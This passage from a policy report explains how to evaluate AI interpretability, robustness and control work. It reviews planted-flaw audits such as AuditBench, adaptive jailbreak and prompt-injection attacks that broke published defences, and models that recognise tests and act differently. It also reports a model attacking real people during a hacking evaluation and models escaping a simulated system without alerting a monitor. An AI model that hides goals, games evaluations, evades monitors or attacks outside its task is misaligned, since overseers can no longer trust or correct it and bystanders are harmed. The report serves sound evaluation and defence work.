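The third condition is a particular problem for interpretability because AI models change so quickly. Reese and colleagues found that trojan detectors that work on image models often fail on language models, and that the TrojAI teams had to do a lot of work to adapt to a new kind of model. By contrast, a speech team moving from ship queries to newspaper sentences could keep most of its recogniser.

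### Planting a flaw and asking teams to find it

Suppose a language model gives a customer bad advice, and two research teams explain why. One team attributes the advice to a group of features inside the model and the other to a pattern in its training data. Both may be right, and an evaluator has no reference explanation to score them against. DARPA's Explainable AI programme had the same problem. An evaluator can avoid it by planting a flaw in a model, as TrojAI's test team did, and asking the teams to find it.

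Researchers first tried this on hidden aims as a game between people. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training in ways the designers did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. But a team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and the players have to be skilled researchers.

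Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with software in *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download, and trained versions of it to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to confess when asked. Combining every behaviour with each type of training material and each method produced 56 models.

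An investigating agent, which ran on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model compared the guesses with the truth and counted a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to 11,648 investigations. These are some of the results:

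| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many text fragments for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the audited model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
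| A change to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all work from outside the model. Five others use its internal activity, which interpretability research studies. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strictly not to confess. One internal tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activity into many features that people can often label. With it, the agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

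The score also depends on who uses the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent investigating the model kept asking general questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent. To compare tools, an evaluator therefore has to use the same investigator for every tool, much as NBS required every speech team to use the same grammar.

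*AuditBench* also lacks some safeguards that NIST developed for its own tests. Nearly all of its creators work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they built the models, the tools and the test. They developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which the overall results appear to include. They also published the models, so teams can fit future tools to them. Most importantly, the set has no clean models, unlike TrojAI's, so a tool that flags every model is not penalised.

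An outside evaluator could fix these problems with fairly little work by adding clean models, keeping some models secret and penalising false alarms, as NIST did in its speaker recognition tests.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

A planted flaw is a useful stand-in only if it resembles flaws that arise by themselves, and no one knows how closely it does. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted flaws may be easier to find. They added each behaviour through a short, narrow round of extra training, and other researchers have shown that such training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in ways that are easy to read. A flaw that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely. An interpretability tool could then score well by detecting the marks of recent training and still miss a flaw without them.

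The *AuditBench* results suggest how much the method of planting matters. The agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations, on average across the tools, when models learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent when they learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. The best tool overall found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of attempts on the first kind of model, but on the second kind no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A sponsor who tested only the first kind would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

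The answer key is also incomplete. Llama has oddities that nobody planted, and an agent that correctly reports one of them gets no credit. TREC had a similar problem with documents that no assessor had read, and TrojAI had one with clean models that turned out to have natural weaknesses. A human judge could check each unexpected report, but that would lose much of the advantage of automatic scoring.

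Babel's surprise language suggests a partial remedy. An interpretability evaluator could publish models with flaws planted in several ways, then test the teams on a planting method they had never seen. If a tool's score collapsed, it had probably learned to recognise the planting. A tool that scored well on the new method would be more likely to work on natural flaws too, though the evaluator would still have chosen every method.

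A sponsor learns more when a tool fails to find a planted flaw than when it succeeds. A tool that can't find a deliberately planted bias, in a model the team can examine freely, is unlikely to find a subtler, unintended one. Planted flaws are therefore useful for weeding out weak methods, but they are a poor basis for certifying that a model is safe.

### Checking a claimed mechanism

Interpretability researchers also try to identify the internal parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, is narrower than finding an unknown flaw.

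An evaluator can know a model's mechanism in advance if the model is small enough. Researchers can write a short program, such as one that reverses a list, and convert it directly into the weights of a network. An interpretability method should then recover the program's steps, and the evaluator can mark each one as found or missed. This makes scoring straightforward, but these networks are much smaller and more orderly than models that have learned from data, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the method works on large models.

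Another approach takes ordinary trained models and checks a claimed mechanism by interfering with it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, does this for five language models and four tasks. It has two tracks. In one, a method has to find the circuit for a task, meaning the parts of the model and the connections between them that matter most for it. In the other, it has to find where the model represents a given concept.

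The main measure for circuits is faithfulness, roughly the share of the model's performance that the circuit can reproduce alone. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the evaluator disables every connection. If a circuit alone gets 82 per cent right, its faithfulness is (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.8. A circuit that contains nearly the whole model would score well without explaining anything, so the evaluator measures faithfulness at several sizes and takes the area under the curve. Here are two invented methods:

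| Share of the model's connections in the circuit | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.66 |

Method A scores higher because it found the important connections first. The evaluator needed no reference explanation because it could check each method's results against the model's own behaviour.

In the concept track, the evaluator changes the concept at the place the method identified and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. For example, if a method has correctly identified where a model stores the carried digit in a sum, changing that digit there should change the total in a predictable way.

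Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did no better in the concept track than the model's unprocessed neurons. The best method, distributed alignment search, is supervised, which means that researchers tell it which concept to look for. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw cannot do that, so the ranking might not carry over to audits. But sparse autoencoders also gave little help overall in *AuditBench*, a very different test, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

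This work has already led to a common task evaluation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which researchers submitted circuits or concept locations for the *MIB* tasks. The organisers scored the submissions in the same way and kept a public leaderboard. Entries that combined several methods or discarded components with unstable effects on the model did particularly well on circuits. Merging several systems had also helped in Babel. The field seems able to make the small, cumulative gains that Liberman observed in language technology.

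However, the scores depend on which tasks and concepts the evaluator chooses. Buyers usually worry more about unexpected mechanisms, but a method could top the leaderboard by finding ones that researchers already expected.

### When the opponent adapts

Robustness is easier to define than interpretability. The usual measure for a language model is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker makes the model do something it should not. The two main threats are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. Developers of defences commonly test them on a published set of known attacks, so the evaluation is much like a speech test.

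Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading this is by attacking 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Some attacks were automatic, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

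Some of the comparisons used the same benchmark for fixed and adapted attacks. Two defences that add instructions to the model's input let through as few as 1 per cent of the benchmark's fixed attacks and more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, the attacks' success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of four filters that screen a model's input still failed 71 per cent of the time.

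Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and in some tests let the attacker see a filter's confidence score. A real attacker may have fewer advantages. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if an ordinary cluster of computers can break it within a day. The work also has some credibility because most of them worked for AI companies, several for Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke was a Google product.

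For an evaluator, this means paying a standing team of attackers, either as well as building a dataset or instead of it. After TrojAI, Reese and colleagues similarly advised organisations to have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or certification body test models before they go into critical systems. Repeatable attacks like those on GARD's test platform are a weaker test, because a real opponent would not keep using the same ones.

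NIST hid its test data from the teams, but a robustness test should give attackers full details of the defence, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The evaluator would have to freeze the defence first, so that its developers could not adjust it during the attack. TrojAI's containers would suit this, because NIST could keep each one and run it again when someone invented a new attack. Sponsors could then see how quickly a defence became less effective.

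A robustness score also depends on how hard the attackers tried. Suppose they beat defence A on 30 per cent of tasks after one day and 90 per cent after ten, and defence B on 60 per cent after one day and 65 per cent after ten. A looks better than B after one day but worse after ten, so an evaluator should report a curve of attack success against effort instead of one number. This year's attackers will also be more skilled than last year's, so the evaluator could keep a few old defences in every round to measure how much harder the test had become, much as some speaker recognition teams reran their old systems.

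Automatic attackers would make all this cheaper. On a selection of the tests, Nasr and colleagues' automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human competitors succeeded in all of them. But this compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, and AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025. Automatic scoring is also difficult, because language models that judge whether an output is harmful can be fooled, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

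Attacks can show that a defence is weak but can never prove that it is strong. At best, a capable team spends a stated amount of time and money and fails to break it. A sponsor can still use that result to compare performers, as long as all of them faced the same team for the same length of time.

### Models that recognise a test

In the older programmes, only the people involved knew that the software was being tested. A speech recogniser works the same way on a test recording as on any other. Many advanced language models, by contrast, can detect from the wording or artificial setting that they are probably being evaluated, and may behave differently as a result.

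This has quickly become common. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some later experimental models. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of episodes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These figures come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable. A model can also consider the question without acting on it.

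Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The score reached the threshold in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's report gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

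The evidence on the direction is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude models were tempted to cheat on a task, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version's only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. Hobbhahn also reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour.

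In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one shifted the scores substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

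A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and an evaluator cannot subtract a fixed amount to correct for this. A model may also wrongly decide that something real is part of the test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. The incident is also an argument for isolating the test system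 from the internet, as NIST did in TrojAI.

Evaluators have relied partly on a model's written reasoning to learn whether it suspects a test, but this is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model capable of that much unwritten reasoning could also work out that it is being tested without writing it down.

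The easiest way for evaluators to limit the problem is to run each test twice, with and without a statement about its purpose, and publish the difference. Replaying real conversations is more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI tests a new model before release on anonymised conversations from a recent model, so that the test looks like ordinary use. An outside body such as NIST would need the company to share these conversations, which raises privacy questions and makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it is testing. Interpretability tools might detect when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it in its output, but someone would first have to evaluate the tools.

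### What could go into a common test now

Mechanism-finding is the part of interpretability most ready to be scored. It has a defined task, automatic scoring and a public competition, and an outside evaluator could contribute mainly by adding secret tasks and models. Planted-flaw audits could follow soon if the test sets include clean models and at least one method of planting that the teams have not seen. A sponsor could use either kind of test to compare methods, but not to show that a model has no flaws.

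Testing the monitors that watch AI agents is also promising, because the evaluator can build a simulated computer system and know exactly what the agent did in it. AISI tested how often models could break out of such a system without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version of the system, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model was tested with its safeguards switched off and still refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all episodes. An evaluator would have to decide whether to publish the 45 or the 16 per cent figure. It would also need to score false alarms, since a monitor that stops every action would catch every escape.

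Robustness is easier to score for image classifiers than for language models. Nasr and colleagues note that simple, inexpensive programs break image defences more reliably than people do, so the evaluator could automate most of the attacks and pay a few experts to adapt them to each defence. For language models, common scoring can begin once a sponsor agrees to pay for a standing team of attackers and accepts that, without reference defences, scores will not be comparable from year to year.

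Evaluators cannot yet score whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is complete, or how an advanced model will behave when it detects no sign of being tested. A sponsor that needs either answer would have to fund research on how to measure it before commissioning an evaluation.

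## How could a neutral evaluator be paired with a programme such as AI Forge?

DARPA plans to fund research on several of these problems through AI Forge, a programme on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems. Universities will do the work in projects of up to a year. CAISI, the NIST unit that tests commercial AI models, is a partner in the programme, but the published plans do not assign CAISI, or anyone outside the programme, to score the results.

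### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

The idea for AI Forge came from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISSI (then CAISI) and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. The programme would study interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, DARPA's term for techniques that make a system reliably carry out what people intend. The administration reasoned that even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to use advanced AI where lives are at stake. It also wanted NIST and other science agencies to develop better ways of measuring AI models, but it did not propose that anyone independently test what the DARPA programme produced.

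In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight companies that build the most advanced AI models and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published in June. *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 challenges, five on each of three subjects, which DARPA planned to revise every six months. One challenge is to trace why an AI agent took a long series of actions. Another is to generate explanations automatically and keep checking them, because a fluent but false explanation could make people trust a system too much.

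DARPA also asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and nearly 130 responded, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), mentioned projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The cap for the first round was $1.5 million.

*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the selection process. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the programme. Each university may submit one proposal on one challenge per round. A Governing Council chooses which teams present in person, then which of those to fund. A year later, the funded teams demonstrate their results to the council.

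In late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first round had closed by then, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. By late November DARPA had reorganised the programme for its second round, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth subject, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes the new subject as verifying difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The page named no first-round winners.

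CAISI gave guidance on the challenges, and GovSignals lists it and IARPA among 13 government sponsors. If the process stays as published, the council that chose the winners will also judge their results, mainly from demonstrations. That is risky because demonstrations can make a system look better than it is, as DARPA's live speech tests of 1987 showed.

The way DARPA spreads its awards is another obstacle to common scoring. It makes several awards a year across nine challenges, so many challenges will probably have only one team or none, and a common task evaluation needs at least two. DARPA could concentrate its awards on fewer challenges, or open the tests to outsiders so that a single funded team could still be compared with others.

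### What DARPA thinks is wrong with today's benchmarks

One of the original challenges, "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance", is about testing AI agents. DARPA says today's benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance" because they are static and only observe what a system does. It considers this a bigger problem than the difficulty of writing hard test questions. The benchmarks also leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and a capable agent can game them once it learns that it is being tested.

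DARPA wants evaluators to intervene during the test, for example by suddenly changing the conditions, and to keep changing the benchmark so that systems cannot learn it. It also wants teams of testers to look for deception and for agents that drift from their goals. These changes would make scores harder to compare over time, unless the evaluator kept some old test material in every round.

DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, not just of average performance, and estimating rare failures takes many trials. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the evaluator would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can find failures faster by creating conditions that make them likely, but the failure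 rate they measure then depends on those conditions and no longer estimates the rate in normal use.

A separate robustness challenge asks for common metrics and test methods that officials could rely on to certify systems. DARPA therefore treats measurement partly as a research problem for universities, as it did in GARD. That is reasonable where nobody yet knows what to measure, but a university that invents a benchmark may also want to compete on it, and someone else would then need to run the test.

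### What NIST has available

NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) already has some of what such a pairing would need. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three launch tests, with 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials. The public safety test uses a detection cost function, as NIST's speaker recognition tests did. None of the three tests covers interpretability or robustness.

Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. NIST treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive material that is not secret. It publishes the results with the names of the organisations that submitted the models. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that scores on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

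DARPA could ask NIST to add an AI Forge task to AITE, which would suit some robustness work. But AITE tests models on hidden data, and an interpretability evaluation would need to test tools on models their developers had not seen. TrojAI's test system, which ran each team's detector on unseen models, would be a better starting point for that. Scheduling could also be a problem, because NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and plans to add only a "very limited number" of tests in the first of AITE's four phases. A research programme with deadlines would need reserved staff and computers.

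### Who has taken up TrojAI's work

No IARPA programme has clearly replaced TrojAI. In April 2025, according to Executive Gov, IARPA's then director, Muller, described possible subjects for a next round, including hallucinations, the effects of skewed training data, and models that reveal classified information when asked politely. A year later IARPA (2026) announced five AI programmes, on subjects such as satellite and aerial imagery, circuit design and online video, but did not describe any of them as work on backdoors or the security of AI models.

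One of AI Forge's original challenges was resilience to poisoned training data and backdoors. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that internet-scale training data is clean, so it wants ways for developers to limit the harm. TrojAI had mostly approached the problem from the position of a buyer with a finished model. None of the nine current challenges has backdoors in its title, though one concerns keeping AI secure "through compromise and disruption".

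SABER, another DARPA programme, develops ways of attacking AI in military vehicles and drones, including by corrupting the data used to retrain it. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May, so the programme is under way. SABER focuses on systems that interpret sensor data, so it does not cover language models.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a programme in which contractors develop attack tools, other DARPA and government research teams supply the vehicles and drones, and a government team designs, runs and evaluates the exercises. The government team can include staff from national laboratories and other federally supported research centres. It is separate from the people whose vehicles it attacks, but it helps to develop the attack tools, so it is less independent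 when it evaluates them.

TrojAI's models remain in use. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, mentioned a project using them at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the programme. He also said he hoped somebody would set up an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, like the American organisation that tests the safety of electrical goods, so that the government could check a model before buying it.

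### Who should run the tests

ITL, the NIST laboratory behind the speech, retrieval and TrojAI evaluations, has the most relevant experience. It knows how to hide test material and run other people's software safely, and it does not compete for AI Forge's funding. Its staff probably have less practice than CAISI's at getting past the safeguards of advanced language models. But CAISI helped to shape the challenges, and the White House's closer control of it in 2026 could make outsiders doubt its results. DARPA could take technical advice from CAISI and leave the scoring to ITL.

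Another option is to use one of the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors of commercial models. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

The proposal applies fairly well to AI Forge. AI Forge's rules bar these centres from doing the programme's research, so they would not be scoring their competitors. However, a centre that hopes for more work from the Defense Department may hesitate to report that a DARPA programme has failed.

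Riverside Research could probably arrange evaluation most quickly by hiring evaluators itself, because it already negotiates the universities' contracts. But that role also gives it an interest in the programme looking well run. An organisation like the one Reese hopes for would be further removed from DARPA, but it would need a steady income, and taking that from the companies whose models it tested would create a different conflict of interest.

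TrojAI shared its evaluation work among four organisations. This brought in specialists in subjects such as reinforcement learning, and could reduce the influence of any one evaluator's habits on the tests. Sharing the work also takes more coordination, and a team that disputes a result may not know whom to ask. If several organisations take part, one should probably have the final say on scoring.

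The evaluator will have to deal with the AI companies. On its programme page, DARPA tells them that taking part in AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Their advice would be valuable, since they know their models best. But they also sell those models to the government, and none of them would have a reason to complain about a test that was too easy for all of them. The evaluator should therefore choose the hidden test material without them.

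### When to hire the evaluator, and with whose money

The quarrel that ended DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s is a reason to hire the evaluator before the research teams. The case is stronger for AI Forge because its projects last only twelve months. If the evaluator started on the same day as the teams and took six months to build a test, the teams would have only six months to use it.

An evaluator who fixes the task too soon may test the wrong thing, so there is an argument for waiting until early research shows what is worth measuring. Research on explaining AI behaviour is still at that early stage. SABER partly addresses this problem. Each of its two exercises lasts nine months and begins with an experiment that uses only existing tools, so the evaluators have a baseline before the new tools arrive. A similar trial of published interpretability methods would also show whether a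 planned metric made sense.

If DARPA paid, the evaluator would have enough money to build the test material, and the universities would have to take part. But DARPA could then narrow the evaluator's task, or end the work along with the programme. If NIST used its own budget, as with OpenMT after 2006, it would have more freedom but much less money. The sum need not be large. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars, which is also the most that one AI Forge project could receive in the first round. If an AI Forge evaluation cost about as much, DARPA could pay for it by funding one or two fewer projects a year.

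Shared funding would probably work best. DARPA would pay to build each test, and NIST would use its own money to maintain the test material and software afterwards, since researchers have gone on using TREC's long after they were built.

### Who may enter, and who sees the results

AI Forge funds only American universities and military academies, and requires project leaders to be citizens or permanent residents, but its evaluation could still be open to others. In Babel and TrojAI, IARPA funded a few teams while NIST let outsiders attempt some or all of the same tests. AI Forge would benefit even more from outside entrants, because few of its projects are likely to share a challenge and the leading companies' own tools would be a demanding comparison.

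Open entry takes more work, since NIST has to run strangers' software securely and answer their questions. It may also help an adversary, who could submit tools to learn which kinds of backdoor the government's best methods miss. A test of tools for classified systems should therefore be closed. For research that DARPA already wants to share under open-source licences, the benefits of open entry seem to outweigh these drawbacks.

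Public results let other researchers build on what worked and make it harder for a sponsor to overstate success, but they can also make teams cautious. The speaker recognition tests left out team names to protect the teams, while AITE publishes team names. In robustness tests, a full account of a successful attack would help criminals until developers had fixed the weakness. The evaluator could publish the scores at once and the details of the attacks some months later.

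DARPA and the evaluator should agree on this schedule in writing before the first test. When officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports in June 2026, outsiders had few commitments to hold those officials to. A written agreement would not stop an administration from suppressing results, but it would let outsiders see that the administration had departed from the schedule.

### Fixed tests or an attack team

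A fixed set of hidden tests is easy to rerun, and every team faces the same difficulty. An attack team is more realistic, but its results depend on how skilled and persistent the attackers are.

SABER relies on attackers, though DARPA makes this less arbitrary by judging attacks on their cost and duration as well as their effect. The attackers also receive no passwords, model weights or other access in advance, because laboratory studies often assume access that a real enemy would not have. For AI Forge, the best choice between fixed tests and attackers depends on the subject. Fixed tests suit research that looks for known mechanisms inside a model, while robustness research needs attackers. Research on finding hidden goals needs both, because someone who hides a goal in a model may know how the detectors work.

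### A worked example

Suppose a sponsor wants tools that can find hidden goals in language models and funds five teams for two years. This programme is invented, and its numbers are meant to show how the choices affect one another.

ITL would run and score the tests, a federally funded laboratory would make the models, and a different laboratory would supply the attack team. All three would start six months before the research teams and spend that time on a trial run with existing tools.

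The evaluators would first have to define a hidden goal, for instance as an outcome that a model pursues in many different conversations without being told to, and denies pursuing when asked. One model might steer users towards a fictional bank. A model with a planted goal would be fit for the test only if it pursued the goal in at least 80 per cent of the situations designed to bring it out, denied it at least 95 per cent of the time when asked, and did about as well on a test of general knowledge as it did before the goal was planted.

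Half the models would be clean. The laboratory would give them as much extra training as the others, but on harmless material, so that a tool could not succeed just by detecting that a model had received extra training.

Each tool would have two hours with a model, including full access to its weights but no internet connection. It would then either declare the model clean or describe the goal in one sentence. It would get only one guess, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* had ten. The score would be:

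score = share of planted goals described correctly − share of clean models wrongly accused

A perfect tool would score 1, and a tool that declared every model clean would score 0. A sponsor that worried more about false accusations could give them more weight, as IARPA did with false alarms in Babel.

| Months | Stage | Models with a goal / clean | Scored submissions per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Teams develop tools on models released with answers | 12 / 12 | 0 |
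| 4–9 | Round 1 | 30 / 30 | 12 |
| 10–16 | Round 2, with a different base model and stricter concealment | 30 / 30 | 12 |
| 17–20 | Teams hand over their finished tools, and the attack team tries to beat them | – | 0 |
| 21–22 | Final holdout test | 90 / 90 | 1 |
| 23–24 | Checks and publication | – | – |

The programme would need 324 models, more than the 194 large language models in TrojAI's collection. If the laboratory rejected the same share of models as TrojAI's test team did, it would have to train about 800. That is a strong reason to start early and to give existing models short rounds of extra training.

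Teams could submit once a week during the last 12 weeks of each round and would learn only their overall score, rounded to the nearest 0.05. With 30 models of each kind, changing one answer moves the score by about 0.03, so a team could not reliably work out the answers one model at a time. Twelve submissions would also be too few to try this on all 60 models.

The limit also reduces the computing needed. If five teams made 12 submissions each, and each submission ran for two hours on each of 60 models, a round would use 7,200 machine-hours, or 30 days on ten machines. At TrojAI's rate of roughly one submission every 12 hours, each team could make 168 submissions in the same 12 weeks, and the round would need about 100,000 machine-hours.

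Some clean models would probably have odd behaviours that nobody planted, as some of TrojAI's clean models did. If a tool described such a behaviour and the evaluators could reproduce it with new prompts, they would remove that model from every team's score.

The final test would have three parts of 60 models each. The laboratory would make one part with methods the teams had seen in earlier rounds, and another with a method it had kept secret, like Babel's surprise language. The attack team would make the remaining part after four months of studying the finished tools. Here are the results of an imaginary team:

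| Part of the final test | Goals described correctly | Clean models accused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar methods | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.60 |
| Secret method | 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.30 |
| Attack team | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0.00 |
| All models | 39 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 0.30 |

The evaluators should publish the three scores separately, because the overall score of 0.30 would hide the most important result, that the tool provides no benefit against someone who has studied it. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.30 is barely larger than chance could explain, while the fall to zero is clearly real. The same margin applies to the first two rounds, with 60 models each, so the sponsor should not drop a team for scoring 0.45 when another scored 0.55.

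Each tool would run a second time on the final models without access to their internal workings, so it could only chat with them. If the score hardly changed, the interpretability part of the tool would have contributed little, even if the tool did well overall. The two runs would take 3,600 machine-hours for the five teams.

A language model could judge the descriptions in the first two rounds, but people should judge the final ones. Five teams, two runs and 90 planted goals produce at most 900 descriptions. If two readers each judged all of them, at a minute per description and without knowing which team wrote which, they would need about 30 hours in total.

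Outsiders could enter both rounds with three submissions each, and could join the final test if they handed over their tools by the funded teams' deadline. At the end, the evaluators would publish the scores, the models from both rounds and the familiar part of the final test. NIST would keep the other 120 models secret and run new tools on them after the programme ended.
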